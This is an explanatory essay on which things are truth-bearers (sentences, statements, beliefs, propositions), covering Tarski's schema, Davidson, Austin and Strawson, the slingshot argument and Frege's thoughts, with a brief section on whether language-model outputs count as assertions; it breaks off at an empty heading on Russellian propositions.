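# What truth-bearers are: thoughts, propositions or sentences

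## What can be true or false: the candidates

A truth-bearer is anything that is true or false. People call many sorts of thing true or false, including a line in a textbook, a rumour, a witness's evidence and a child's belief about where the sun goes at night. Philosophers ask which of these are true or false in their own right, and which only through their connection with something else. The answer bears on the nature of truth. According to the correspondence theory, truth is a match between a truth-bearer and something separate from it in the world. According to the identity theory, a true thought is a fact, rather than something that matches one. Both theories need an account of which things are truth-bearers, and sentences, states of mind and abstract contents are very different candidates. Computer programs now produce sentences such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" without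 any person composing them, a case nobody had in mind when the question first arose.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Truth* lists eleven candidates, including theories, doctrines and opinions, and ends the list with "etc." David (2004), in *Theories of truth*, finds that most discussion revolves around sentences, statements, beliefs and propositions. A proposition, in the neutral sense of the word, is what a declarative sentence expresses, and other sentences can express it too. Some uses of "true" fall outside the subject. In "a true friend", for example, the word means "genuine", not true in the way a report can be.

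### One sentence and what surrounds it

Suppose a geography teacher writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" on a whiteboard and a pupil copies it into a notebook. There are two sentences if we count sentence tokens, one in marker ink and one in pencil. There is only one if we count sentence types, because both inscriptions are occurrences of the same repeatable string of English words with its grammar. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced this vocabulary in 1906, observing that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one word "the". Tokens have places and dates, and the teacher can wipe hers off the board without erasing the type. Philosophers usually take types to be abstract, though Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, reports that some doubt that types exist.

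An utterance is the event in which someone produces a token. The teacher's act of writing takes five seconds, but the ink stays until the end of the lesson. In speech the two are hard to distinguish because the sounds last only as long as the speaking, and many authors use "utterance" and "token" interchangeably.

Another candidate is the statement, which is what the teacher tells the class by using that sentence on that occasion. Strawson (1950) emphasised this in *On Referring*. The lecture notes *Strawson & Donnellan on Referring & Denoting* set out his distinction between a sentence, an utterance of it, and a use of it, in which words like "I" and "here" refer to a particular person or place. On Strawson's view, meaning belongs to the sentence, and truth or falsity to the use. For example, "I live in Canberra" has the same meaning whoever says it, but some speakers use it to state a truth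 and others a falsehood. The teacher's sentence contains no "I", but its verb is in the present tense, so what it is used to state depends on when it is used. In 1905 the Australian Parliament sat in Melbourne, so anyone who wrote the same words then wrote something false.

When a pupil learns from her teacher that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the noun "belief" can refer to two things. One is her state of believing, which began during the lesson, may be firm or shaky, and belongs to her alone. The other is the content she believes, that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which she shares with her teacher and millions of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* calls it highly questionable whether the state can be true at all; if it can, it is true only because the content is. An episode of thinking, such as recalling the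 answer in an exam, is a mental event that also belongs to her alone.

The last candidate is a fact, which is something that is the case, for instance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Facts appear on the Internet Encyclopedia's list, but they fit poorly with the other candidates. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is also a sentence type with tokens. People utter it and make statements with it, and many believe it, but it is false, so there is no corresponding fact.

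### Primary and derivative truth-bearers

A primary truth-bearer is true or false in its own right, and a derivative one is true or false because of its relation to a primary one. Suppose that propositions are primary. Then the sentence on the whiteboard is true because it expresses a true proposition, and the pupil's belief is true because what she believes is a true proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "true" to "healthy". An organism is healthy in the basic sense, and food is healthy because it contributes to an organism's health, so the two uses have different but related meanings.

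David thinks it unlikely that any single feature makes sentences, statements, beliefs and propositions all true. Without one, a general theory of truth would be a list of alternatives: something is true if it is a true sentence, a true statement, a true belief or a true proposition. That is correct but not very illuminating, since it leaves out how the four are related. The remedy is to choose one kind as basic, explain its truth in terms that do not already contain the notion of truth, and define truth for the other kinds through their relations to the basic one.

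The choice of primary truth-bearer determines what a person has to check. If propositions are primary, a person checking the whiteboard has to find out which proposition the English words express, and then whether that proposition is true of the government of Australia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that these steps are separate with the sentence "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun", which would have been false if English speakers had given the name "Saturn" to some other planet, even with nothing in the solar system altered. If sentence tokens are primary, there is no proposition behind the ink to identify, but the checker still has to know which language the ink is in and when someone wrote it. If states of believing are primary, nothing is true until there is a believer, which makes a great difference for sentences produced by a machine.

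The choice of truth-bearer also determines which theories of truth are rivals. Someone can consistently accept the identity theory for propositions and a correspondence theory for sentences, because the two theories are about different things. Textbooks present theories of truth as competitors on the assumption that they all concern the same kind of primary truth-bearer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that assumption a pretence.

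### What a truth-bearer has to do

Philosophers judge the candidates against several requirements. One is that different speakers, including speakers of different languages, should be able to share a truth-bearer. A Czech, a Norwegian and an English speaker who each say that Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun state the same truth. Ink marks meet this requirement poorly. A teacher in Lyon who writes "Canberra est la capitale de l'Australie" agrees with a colleague who writes the same thing in English, although she produces different marks, of a different type.

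A truth-bearer should also be something people can believe. Believing, doubting and wanting are propositional attitudes, states directed at a proposition, and people easily make inferences that connect them. If Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr, then Charles believes that cats purr. Treating what Thomas said and what Charles believes as the same thing explains such inferences smoothly, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositions* counts as a great advantage.

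Most philosophers want a truth-bearer to keep its truth-value, its truth or falsity, across places and times. Suppose Smith, in London, sees rain and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, trusts yesterday's forecast and also believes that it is raining, but it is sunny there. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so on this view they cannot believe the same thing. The usual solution is to include the place and time in the content, so that Smith's belief is about rain in London at that hour. But the English words "it is raining" seem to mean the same in both cities, so their meaning would then differ from what is believed. Such problems give some support to the philosopher David Lewis's suspicion that our conception of a proposition is "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata".

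A person can assert the sentence "If Sydney is the capital of Australia, Parliament sits beside the harbour" while believing neither half. Whether the whole sentence is true has to do with whether its halves are true or false, so the halves must be true or false even when nobody asserts or believes them. This is one of the two main reasons why beliefs, judgements and assertions have lost favour as primary truth-bearers; the other is the double meaning of "belief" and similar words. A proposition, unlike a belief, can be something that nobody believes. Logic needs such truth-bearers too, because it studies what follows from what, whether or not anyone accepts the premises. One proposition entails another when the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been.

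The oldest difficulty is explaining falsehood. An argument of the Sophists, which appears in several of Plato's dialogues, seems to rule out false judgement. To judge falsely is to judge what is not, but what is not isn't there to be judged, so whoever judges falsely judges nothing and therefore does not judge. Plato's answer, in the *Sophist*, was that even a simple sentence is a complex whole. "Theaetetus sits" combines a name and a verb, and it is false when Theaetetus, who exists, is in some state other than sitting, which is also a real state. Similarly, the Sydney sentence is false because it combines a real city with a real property, being the capital of Australia, that the city doesn't have. There are no false facts, so facts alone cannot be what people believe when they are wrong.

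The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses some of these roles to define propositions as the sharable objects of the attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. This definition excludes episodes of thinking, because two people cannot share one, and facts, because they cannot be false. It remains open whether anything fits the definition.

### Sense and reference

If two people can share a content, it must be possible to say when two sentences have the same content. The German logician Gottlob Frege took up a form of this problem in 1892. Hesperus is an old name for the evening star and Phosphorus for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Anyone can accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" without looking at the sky, but astronomers had to discover that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. Yet if a name contributed only the object it stands for to a sentence, the two sentences would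 be equally informative.

Frege concluded that a name has a reference, here the planet Venus, and also a sense, which contains what *On Sense and Reference* calls the "mode of presentation". "Hesperus" presents Venus as the bright body seen in the evening, and "Phosphorus" presents it as the one seen in the morning. A sentence also has a reference, which is its truth-value, and a sense, which Frege called a thought. The senses of the words make up the thought, so "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express different thoughts. Someone who knows no astronomy can believe one and doubt the other without making a logical error.

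According to *Frege on Truths, Truth and the True* (2008), Frege held that thoughts are what is primarily true or false. In his 1918 essay "The Thought", he placed them in a "third realm", separate from both the things we perceive and the ideas in anyone's mind, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions them as if they were mental entities. Many people can grasp the same thought, and a thought can be true even if nobody has grasped it. Frege's thoughts are one kind of proposition. Bertrand Russell described another kind in 1903, made up of the objects and properties the proposition is about.

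### How a language model comes to write the sentence

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text called tokens. A token in this sense, which is unrelated to Peirce's, is a word or part of a word. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might be split into "un", "believe" and "able". Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it picks a special token that ends the answer. Developers train the model by running it over a vast amount of written text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained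 model gives "Canberra" a high probability, and "Sydney" some probability too, because people write both. At this stage the model only continues documents, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. People or other models compare several answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. The resulting system responds to a question with a declarative sentence.

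*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) quotes a response from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct: "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A version trained further with the paper's method produced the same sentence, followed by the false claims that Canberra is the largest city in Australia, lies on the northern coast and has over three million inhabitants.

*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has a stranger example. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its working before it answers, was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. It got the answer wrong, and its working included the clause "Then there's Sydney, which is the capital". The working had been going through Australian cities, so the clause may mean that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is false. But the next sentence mentions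 New South Wales, and Sydney is the capital of that state. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the speaker's intention determines whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. One could ask the pupil what she had meant, but it is far from obvious that the model has an intention to consult.

When a model outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", similar doubts apply to almost every item in the whiteboard example, so it is unclear which of them is there to be true. Marks on a screen may have the shape of an English sentence without being one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that a wave that happens to leave the shape of "Spain" in the sand has not produced a token of the word. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the argument that assertion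 requires intention, so a model without intentions could make only a "quasi-assertion", even if its readers learn just as much from it. It is even more doubtful whether there is any state of believing behind the words. The fact about Canberra, at least, does not depend on what any machine writes.

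## Sentences as truth-bearers

Anyone who takes sentences to be the primary truth-bearers starts from something easy to find. Anyone can read the words "Canberra is the capital of Australia" on a whiteboard, and whether they are true depends on which city is Australia's capital. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave this view its most exact form. He lectured on the definition of truth in 1930 and published a monograph on it in 1933, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. In a less technical account in English, *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), Tarski mentions that people also call beliefs and propositions true, but remarks that the meaning of "proposition" seems never to have become quite clear. He applies "true" to sentences for convenience, and allows that someone might later extend it to other things.

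### Tarski's schema

Tarski wanted to keep Aristotle's idea that to speak truly is to say of what is that it is. He thought that the usual modern version, on which a true sentence agrees with reality, was too vague to serve as a definition. In its place he put a schema:

S is true if and only if p.

In the schema "S is true if and only if p", we replace "p" with a sentence and "S" with a name of that sentence, which we can form by putting the sentence in quotation marks. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia. The left side is about a string of six English words and the right side is about a city, so the instance is not empty, though it looks it. The difference is plainer when the sentence belongs to another language, as in "Canberra est la capitale de l'Australie" is true in French if and only if Canberra is the capital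 of Australia. An instance can also be correct when the sentence is false. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Sydney is the capital of Australia, and neither side holds.

Tarski called each instance a partial definition of truth because it explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. A definition of truth for a whole language is adequate, in his sense, if every instance for that language follows from it. He called this test Convention T, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. Since most languages have infinitely many sentences, nobody can meet the test by listing every instance. The definition has to use the way long sentences are built from short ones.

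### A language with two names

A very small language is enough to show the method. It has two names, "c" and "s", one predicate, "K", a sign for "not", "¬", and a sign for "and", "∧". Five rules, stated in English, define truth for it:

1. "c" refers to Canberra, and "s" refers to Sydney.
2. "K" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is the capital of Australia.
3. "K" followed by a name is true if and only if "K" applies to what the name refers to.
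4. "¬A" is true if and only if "A" is not true.
5. "(A ∧ B)" is true if and only if "A" is true and "B" is true.

By rule 5, the sentence "(Kc ∧ ¬Ks)" is true if and only if "Kc" is true and "¬Ks" is true. By rule 3, "Kc" is true if and only if "K" applies to what "c" refers to, which by rules 1 and 2 means that Canberra is the capital of Australia. By rule 4, "¬Ks" is true if and only if "Ks" is not true, which by rules 1, 2 and 3 means that Sydney is not the capital of Australia. So "(Kc ∧ ¬Ks)" is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia and Sydney is not.

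That last sentence is an instance of Tarski's schema, and we derived it without using any facts about Australia. We need those facts only to tell whether the quoted sentence is true, which it is, because Canberra is the capital and Sydney isn't. The same five rules give the truth conditions of "¬(¬Kc ∧ ¬Ks)" and of every other sentence of the language, however long.

In richer languages, some sentences are built from expressions that are not sentences. "Something is the capital of Australia" is built from "x is the capital of Australia", which is neither true nor false because "x" names nothing. Tarski therefore started from satisfaction, a relation between objects and such expressions. Canberra satisfies "x is the capital of Australia", and Sydney does not. He defined satisfaction for the simplest expressions first and then for compound ones. A sentence has no free "x", so either every object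 satisfies it, and it is true, or none does, and it is false.

The rules are stated in English rather than in the little language itself to avoid a contradiction. Suppose the only sentence on the whiteboard is "The sentence on the whiteboard is not true". By the schema, that sentence is true if and only if the sentence on the whiteboard is not true. Since it is the sentence on the whiteboard, it is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski blamed the contradiction on languages that contain their own word "true" and all the instances of the schema for it. He defined truth for one language, the object language, in a different, logically stronger language, the metalanguage. English contains its own word "true" and nobody has specified its structure exactly, so he thought the method could apply to English only approximately, through a tidier language that stays as close to it as possible.

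### What the definition leaves open

The five rules define truth in one small language. A second language would need its own rules, and the two sets of rules would not explain what truth in one language has in common with truth in the other. Tarski accepted that truth must always be relative to a language, because the same string of words can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another. He could use the schema to test a definition for each language, but the schema does not itself define truth.

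Rule 1 also relies on "c" referring to Canberra, without explaining what connects a letter or a sound with a city. The American philosopher Hartry Field made this objection in 1972. He compared such a rule with a definition of chemical valence that merely lists each element beside its number, and asked for an explanation of reference in terms of people and their surroundings. The missing explanation is not a problem in an invented language, because its inventor decides what the names stand for, but the speakers of a natural language made no such decision.

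The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought the definition was still useful, but for a different purpose. In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), he treats truth as already understood and uses rules like Tarski's to show how the meanings of sentences depend on their words. He concedes that such a theory gives no new information about when a single sentence is true. It connects the truth of that sentence with words that recur in others, as "K" recurs in "Kc" and "Ks".

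An instance of the schema can be correct and still be a poor guide to the sentence's meaning. Davidson's example is that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. The equivalence holds because both sides are true. He answers that a theory would have to get the right result for every sentence on the basis of its structure, and that it is hard to see how a theory that implied this equivalence could do so. In a language as small as ours, however, a theory could easily get every truth-value right and still be a poor guide to meaning. We could rewrite rule 2 so that "K" applies to a thing if and only if it is the city where the Australian Parliament sits. Every sentence would keep its truth-value, but "Kc" would no longer have to mean that Canberra is the capital. Davidson's answer depends on the language having enough other sentences to reveal the difference, and he later added evidence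 about which sentences its speakers hold true and when.

### "It is raining here now"

The sentences so far had the same truth-value whoever used them at a given time. But the truth-value of "It is raining here now" also depends on where it is said. Suppose Smith says it in rainy London and Ramirez says it in sunny Madrid. If the sentence type is the truth-bearer, it is both true and false. Treating sentence tokens as the truth-bearers avoids the contradiction, because Smith and Ramirez each produce their own token. But there are too few tokens to express every truth. A pack of cards, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, can be in about 8×10^67 different orders, and nobody will ever write down a sentence for each.

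W. V. Quine kept sentence types as truth-bearers, but replaced context-dependent sentences with what he called eternal sentences, whose truth-value stays the same whoever utters them and whenever they do. We can turn "It is raining here now" into an eternal sentence by replacing "here" with a place and "now" with a date, and by reading the verb as tenseless. The result is "It rains in central London at 3 p.m. on 4 March 2024". Someone in Madrid can write this a year later and its truth-value will be the same. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" also needs a date and a tenseless verb, because its present tense refers to the time of utterance.

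A sentence that states the place and time is suitable for a record of the weather, but it does not replace "It is raining here now". Suppose a woman in London has read, and believes, that it rains there at 3 p.m. on 4 March. If she has lost track of the time, she may still leave her umbrella at home. She takes the umbrella when she learns that it is raining here now. Davidson thinks that we cannot remove words like "I", "now" and "that" from a natural language without loss or radical change, so he keeps the sentence as it is and adjusts the notion of truth.

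Davidson treats truth as a relation between a sentence, a person and a time. For example, "I am tired" is true as (potentially) spoken by p at t if and only if p is tired at t. Similarly, "It is raining here now" is true as spoken by p at t if and only if it is raining at t where p is at t. For Smith in London at three o'clock, the sentence is true if and only if it is raining in London at three o'clock, while for Ramirez in Madrid its truth depends on whether it is raining in Madrid. The same sentence can therefore be true for Smith and false for Ramirez without contradiction, just as a man can be taller than his sister and shorter than his father.

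The word "potentially" removes the shortage of tokens, because the sentence, the person and the time exist whether or not the person speaks. We have to apply the rule directly to the person and time, without imagining that she speaks. "I am not speaking now" is true for a person at a time if and only if she is not speaking at that time, so it is true for a silent person, even though she would have made it false by uttering it. The rule also needs someone or something to count as the speaker, which will matter when a language model outputs "I".

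### Two languages, ambiguity and truths without words

The teacher in Lyon and her English colleague seem to state one truth, though they write two sentences. Someone who holds that sentences are truth-bearers can reply that there are two truths, one in French and one in English, with the same truth condition. A theory of truth for French and one for English, both stated in English, give the same words after "is true if and only if" for the two sentences.

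The reply works less well for belief. We want to say the two teachers believe the same thing, but it isn't obvious which sentence that could be. Davidson recalls an early proposal by Rudolf Carnap, on which "John believes that the earth is round" means roughly that John responds affirmatively to "the earth is round" as an English sentence. Carnap gave it up after Benson Mates pointed out that John might assent to one sentence and not to another, however close in meaning the two were. Davidson himself suggested in 1968 that such reports contain a hidden demonstrative. We say "She believes that", and then produce a sentence of our own, "Canberra is the capital of Australia", for the word "that" to point to. The report is correct if our sentence says the same as whatever she believes. This account avoids propositions but still relies on the notion of saying the same, and a defender of propositions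 will reply that two sentences say the same when they express the same proposition. Neither side has an easy test for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people complain it is unclear when propositions are the same and when they are merely similar, and that they make a like complaint about sameness of meaning.

Ambiguity causes little trouble for a definition of truth if the metalanguage, the language in which the definition is stated, has the same ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" is true if and only if a bat is stuck in the window, and if "bat" has two meanings on the left, it has the same two on the right. Davidson says that the definition will not give false results as long as we translate ambiguity by ambiguity. But if the metalanguage is French, which has one word for the animal and another for the sports equipment, the theorist has to choose. She can treat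 the English string as two sentences with the same spelling and state a rule for each. Someone reading the window cleaner's notebook then cannot tell from the shape of the words alone which sentence is there, and needs to know something about the window cleaner.

Truths that nobody has put into words are harder to deal with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if sentence tokens were the truth-bearers and there had never been any language-users, there would have been no truths, not even the truth that there were no language-users. One can answer that our own sentence "There are no speakers" describes such a world correctly, although nobody in it could have said so. That seems right, but it helps only where we have a suitable sentence.

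There are not enough sentences to have one for every truth about the real numbers. A language with a finite alphabet has no more finite sentences than there are whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Most real numbers therefore have no name or description in the language, yet it is either true or not true of each that it is greater than two. Tarski's definition of truth weakens this objection considerably. A number can satisfy "x is greater than two" without having a name, and "Every number greater than two is greater than one" is about all such numbers, including those we cannot single out. But there still cannot be a separate true sentence for each number, so anyone who wants a separate truth for each needs another kind of truth-bearer.

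### Austin, Strawson and the rain in London

Tarski's rules mention cities and what they are like, but not facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his theory eliminates talk of facts and correspondence, and that he came to regret using the word "correspondence" to explain it. Many philosophers nevertheless hold that a true sentence, as a whole, matches something in the world.

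J. L. Austin defended a modest version of the view that sentences are truth-bearers in his 1950 paper *Truth*. Strictly speaking, his truth-bearers are statements, which people make by using sentences on particular occasions. He thought that two sets of conventions connect words with the world. Descriptive conventions tie a sentence to a type of situation, and demonstrative conventions tie a statement made with that sentence to a particular situation. The statement is true when the particular situation is of the type tied to the sentence.

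When Smith says "It is raining here now", the descriptive conventions of English connect "it is raining" with situations in which rain is falling. The demonstrative conventions, together with where and when he is speaking, pick out the situation in London at three o'clock. Rain is falling there then, so his statement is true. Ramirez uses the same words to describe the same type of situation, but he is referring to a particular situation in Madrid, where it is dry, so his statement is false. Davidson says that Austin's paper more than hints at Davidson's own treatment of "I" and "now".

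Austin's account has two attractions. It explains falsehood without positing false facts, because a false statement is about a real situation that isn't of the type the sentence describes. It also doesn't require a sentence to resemble what makes it true, since any words could have been tied to rain, just as any flag could signal a storm.

P. F. Strawson replied to Austin in the same year. He agreed that when someone says that the cat has mange, part of what she says refers to a cat, which is a thing in the world. But he denied that the world also contains the fact that the cat has mange, for her statement to match. We can say where a thing is and when an event happened, but it makes little sense to ask for the location or size of the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. In Strawson's view, a fact is what a true statement states, not what it is about. If so, we can't test a statement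 by matching it to a fact, since the only way to specify the fact is to make the statement again.

Austin defended his position in a later paper, *Unfair to Facts*, pointing out that we also call events and conditions facts. The collapse of Germany was an event, with a date, and it was also a fact. The cat's mangy condition, also a fact, is something a vet can examine. English usage supports both Austin and Strawson, since we can say "The collapse is a fact" as well as "It is a fact that Germany collapsed". Strawson's view is stronger where no single situation is available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether the claim that there are no pink elephants on the table corresponds to the same situation as the claim that there are no green ones. We may check both by looking at the same bare table, but they are different claims, and we can tell which one we are checking only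 from the words. If Strawson is right that facts are simply what true statements state, a true statement is much closer to a fact than the correspondence theory allows, an idea that the identity theory develops.

### The slingshot

Strawson's objection was that facts are the wrong kind of thing to be in the world. Davidson argued in 1969, in *True to the Facts*, that if true statements correspond to facts, they all correspond to the same one. Philosophers call this argument the slingshot. Davidson's own wording, which Sprachlogik (2011) reprints, uses the ancient philosopher Diogenes. Take two true sentences that have nothing to do with each other, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Snow is white", and consider four lines:

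1. Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. The x such that (x is Diogenes and Canberra is the capital of Australia) is the x such that x is Diogenes.
3. The x such that (x is Diogenes and snow is white) is the x such that x is Diogenes.
4. Snow is white.

If Canberra is the capital, both descriptions in line 2 fit Diogenes and nobody else, so line 2 is true, because Diogenes is identical to himself. If Canberra isn't the capital, the first description fits nothing, so line 2 is false. Lines 1 and 2 are therefore true in exactly the same circumstances, which makes them logically equivalent. If logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact, then lines 1 and 2 correspond to the same fact.

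Line 3 replaces the first description in line 2 with a new one. Both descriptions refer to Diogenes, since Canberra is the capital and snow is white. Suppose that replacing a description in a sentence with another that refers to the same thing doesn't change which fact the sentence corresponds to. Then lines 2 and 3 correspond to the same fact. Line 3 is logically equivalent to line 4 for the same reason that line 1 is to line 2. So "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Snow is white" correspond to the same fact. We could have used any two true sentences, so there is at most one fact, which philosophers have called the Great Fact. If Davidson is right, saying that a sentence corresponds to a fact tells us only that it is true.

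The argument relies mainly on two assumptions, that logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact and that exchanging descriptions of the same thing makes no difference to the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* lists two further assumptions, that line 2 is equivalent to line 1 and that the two descriptions refer to the same thing, and describes both as correct given standard logic and Bertrand Russell's account of descriptions. Davidson had already used a similar argument in *Truth and Meaning* to conclude that all sentences with the same truth-value have the same reference. He took that argument to be essentially Frege's.

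Some versions of the argument don't put a sentence about Australia inside a description of a Greek. Cohen (2008) uses the fact that "Bill is a Democrat" is equivalent to "Bill is the Democrat who is Bill", together with a "bridge" sentence that mentions both of the things being discussed. In our example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is equivalent to "Canberra is the x such that x is Canberra and x is the capital of Australia". We replace that description with "the x such that x is Canberra and x is smaller than Sydney", which also refers to Canberra. The result is equivalent to our bridge sentence, "Canberra is smaller than Sydney", which is also equivalent to "Sydney is the x such that x is Sydney and Canberra is smaller than x". Replacing the description again gives us "Sydney is the x such that x is Sydney and x is on the coast", which is equivalent to "Sydney is on the coast".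 Every sentence in the argument is about one or both of the cities, yet we have moved from one fact to a plainly different one.

Many philosophers, including John Searle, Jon Barwise and John Perry, reject the first assumption because logical equivalence guarantees only that two sentences are true in the same circumstances, not that they are about the same things. "Canberra is Canberra" and "If it is raining, it is raining" are both true in every circumstance, so on the first assumption they correspond to the same fact, although one is about a city and the other about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Truth* describes a common version of the correspondence theory, on which a fact has particular things and properties as its parts. On this view, the fact in line 1 contains Canberra and the property of being Australia's capital, while any fact in line 2 would also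 involve Diogenes and identity. A correspondence theorist who accepts it has no reason to accept the step from line 1 to line 2.

If we say this, we can no longer tell facts apart by the possible worlds in which they exist, because two different facts may exist in exactly the same worlds. Facts become almost as fine-grained as the sentences that state them, which will strengthen Strawson's suspicion that they are only shadows of sentences. Barry Taylor avoids part of this problem by narrowing what counts as logic. If "is identical with" and "the x such that" are not logical words, lines 1 and 2 are not logically equivalent, so he can keep the first assumption and still block the argument.

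Some philosophers, again including Barwise and Perry, also reject the second assumption. For Russell, a description is not a name. On his view, "The x such that x is John's favourite philosopher is Socrates" says that John has exactly one favourite philosopher and that this philosopher is Socrates. Even if that is true, the sentence hardly seems to state the same fact as "The x such that x is Socrates is Socrates", which does not mention John. The assumption is much more plausible for people who think that descriptions stand for things in the way names do. But they have less reason to grant the first assumption here, because line 2 would be about Diogenes as directly as line 1 is about Canberra.

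So the slingshot rules out only a correspondence theory that has separate facts and accepts both assumptions, and hardly anyone who believes in structured facts should accept both. It does not show that there is only one fact. In 1969 Davidson himself still took truth to involve a relation to the world, but he proposed that Tarski's notion of satisfaction could explain that relation where facts had failed. "Kc" is true because "c" refers to Canberra and Canberra satisfies "x is the capital of Australia", which relates words to a city without using a fact. However, on Tarski's definition every object satisfies every true sentence, so all true sentences are related to the same things, just as they were with the Great Fact. They differ only in the steps that lead to this result, which involve Canberra for one sentence and snow for another.

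## Propositions as truth-bearers

If sentences are the truth-bearers, it is hard to say what an English teacher and a French teacher both believe, and most truths about the real numbers have no sentence that expresses them. Philosophers introduce propositions to solve both problems. Suppose an English speaker says "Snow is white" and a German speaker says "Schnee ist weiß". They have said the same thing, but it can't be either sentence, because each speaker used only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) presents the usual conclusion that both speakers said something non-linguistic, a proposition, and that the two sentences are true because the proposition is true.

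On its own, this argument is weak. Two red things have something in common, but it doesn't follow that there is a third thing, redness, to which both are related. Likewise, two sentences could have the same meaning without there being a separate thing that both mean.

A better argument starts from belief. What the pupil believes about Canberra is true, and a classmate can share it and her brother can deny it. These points are about what she believes, not her believing it. Anyone who accepts them also seems to accept that there are things that people share, deny and get right or wrong, and "proposition" is just a word for those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Metaphysics 101 argument, after the speech students hear in a first course. It works equally well in German, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of English. But it is surprising that such uncontroversial premises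 lead to the conclusion that a whole class of entities exists.

Propositions can also be true when nobody has said or thought them. There would still have been rocks if no thinking creatures had ever evolved, so the proposition that there are rocks could be true in a world without minds. If only something that exists can be true, that proposition could also exist without minds, so it cannot be anyone's sentence or belief. But a proposition might be true of a mindless world without existing in it, just as our sentence "There are no speakers" correctly describes a world in which nobody could have said it. Whether this reply works depends on what possible worlds are. If a world is a set of propositions that could all be true together, for example, the reply fails because propositions exist in every world.

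### Lewis's doubt

Philosophers want propositions to be the meanings of sentences, the objects of belief and the primary truth-bearers. In 1986 David Lewis wrote of "conflicting desiderata" and suspected that nothing could meet all these demands. The sentence "it is raining" has already raised a problem of this kind, and tense raises a similar one.

"Parliament once sat in Melbourne" seems to be true because what "Parliament sits in Melbourne" means was true at some earlier time. If so, that meaning was true in 1905 and is false now. But suppose a clerk believed in 1905 that Parliament sat in Melbourne, and a tourist believes today that it sits there. The clerk was right and the tourist is wrong, so they seem to believe different things. What people believe, unlike the meaning of the sentence, apparently can't change its truth-value.

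The philosopher Jeffrey King thinks the conflict is only apparent. On his analysis, "Parliament once sat in Melbourne" means that there is an earlier time at which Parliament sits in Melbourne, so nothing has to change from true to false. This requires verbs like "sits" to have an unspoken place for a time, which is controversial.

Lewis did not conclude that there are no propositions. He was willing to use different entities for different jobs. We can see why by asking when two sentences express the same proposition, for which two pairs of sentences are useful. The planet pair is "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright". The arithmetic pair is "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof of it for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles found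 one in 1994. People can believe one sentence of either pair and doubt the other, so if propositions are what people believe, each pair should express two propositions. (Whether a language model treats two sentences as saying the same thing is a question for experiments.)

### Frege's thoughts

For Frege, a thought consists of senses, so the thought that Hesperus is bright doesn't contain the planet. Two sentences express the same thought when they combine the same senses in the same way. As a practical test, Frege held that two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both can accept one and doubt the other. The sentences in each of our pairs therefore express different thoughts, as they should.

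Frege's test is so strict that it may count two sentences as expressing different thoughts even when they seem to say the same thing. Saul Kripke imagined a French boy, Pierre, who hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and accepts "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and rejects "London is pretty" without realising that London is Londres. Pierre understands both sentences as well as most people do. By Frege's test they express different thoughts, although each is the standard translation of the other. One of the main reasons for believing in propositions was that sentences in different languages can have the same content.

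It is also hard to say what the sense of a name is. Kripke argued in the early 1970s that names are rigid designators, which means that they refer to the same thing in every possible world. On his view, the sense of "Hesperus" cannot be a condition, such as being the bright body seen in the evening, with the name referring to whatever meets it. When we ask what would have happened if Venus had been visible only in the morning, we are still asking about Hesperus, even though Hesperus would not have met that condition.

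It is also unclear how anyone comes to know thoughts in Frege's sense, because they are abstract and so do not reflect light or make sounds. Frege wrote that a thinker grasps a thought and thereby brings it into action, but this does not explain what grasping is.

### Russellian propositions

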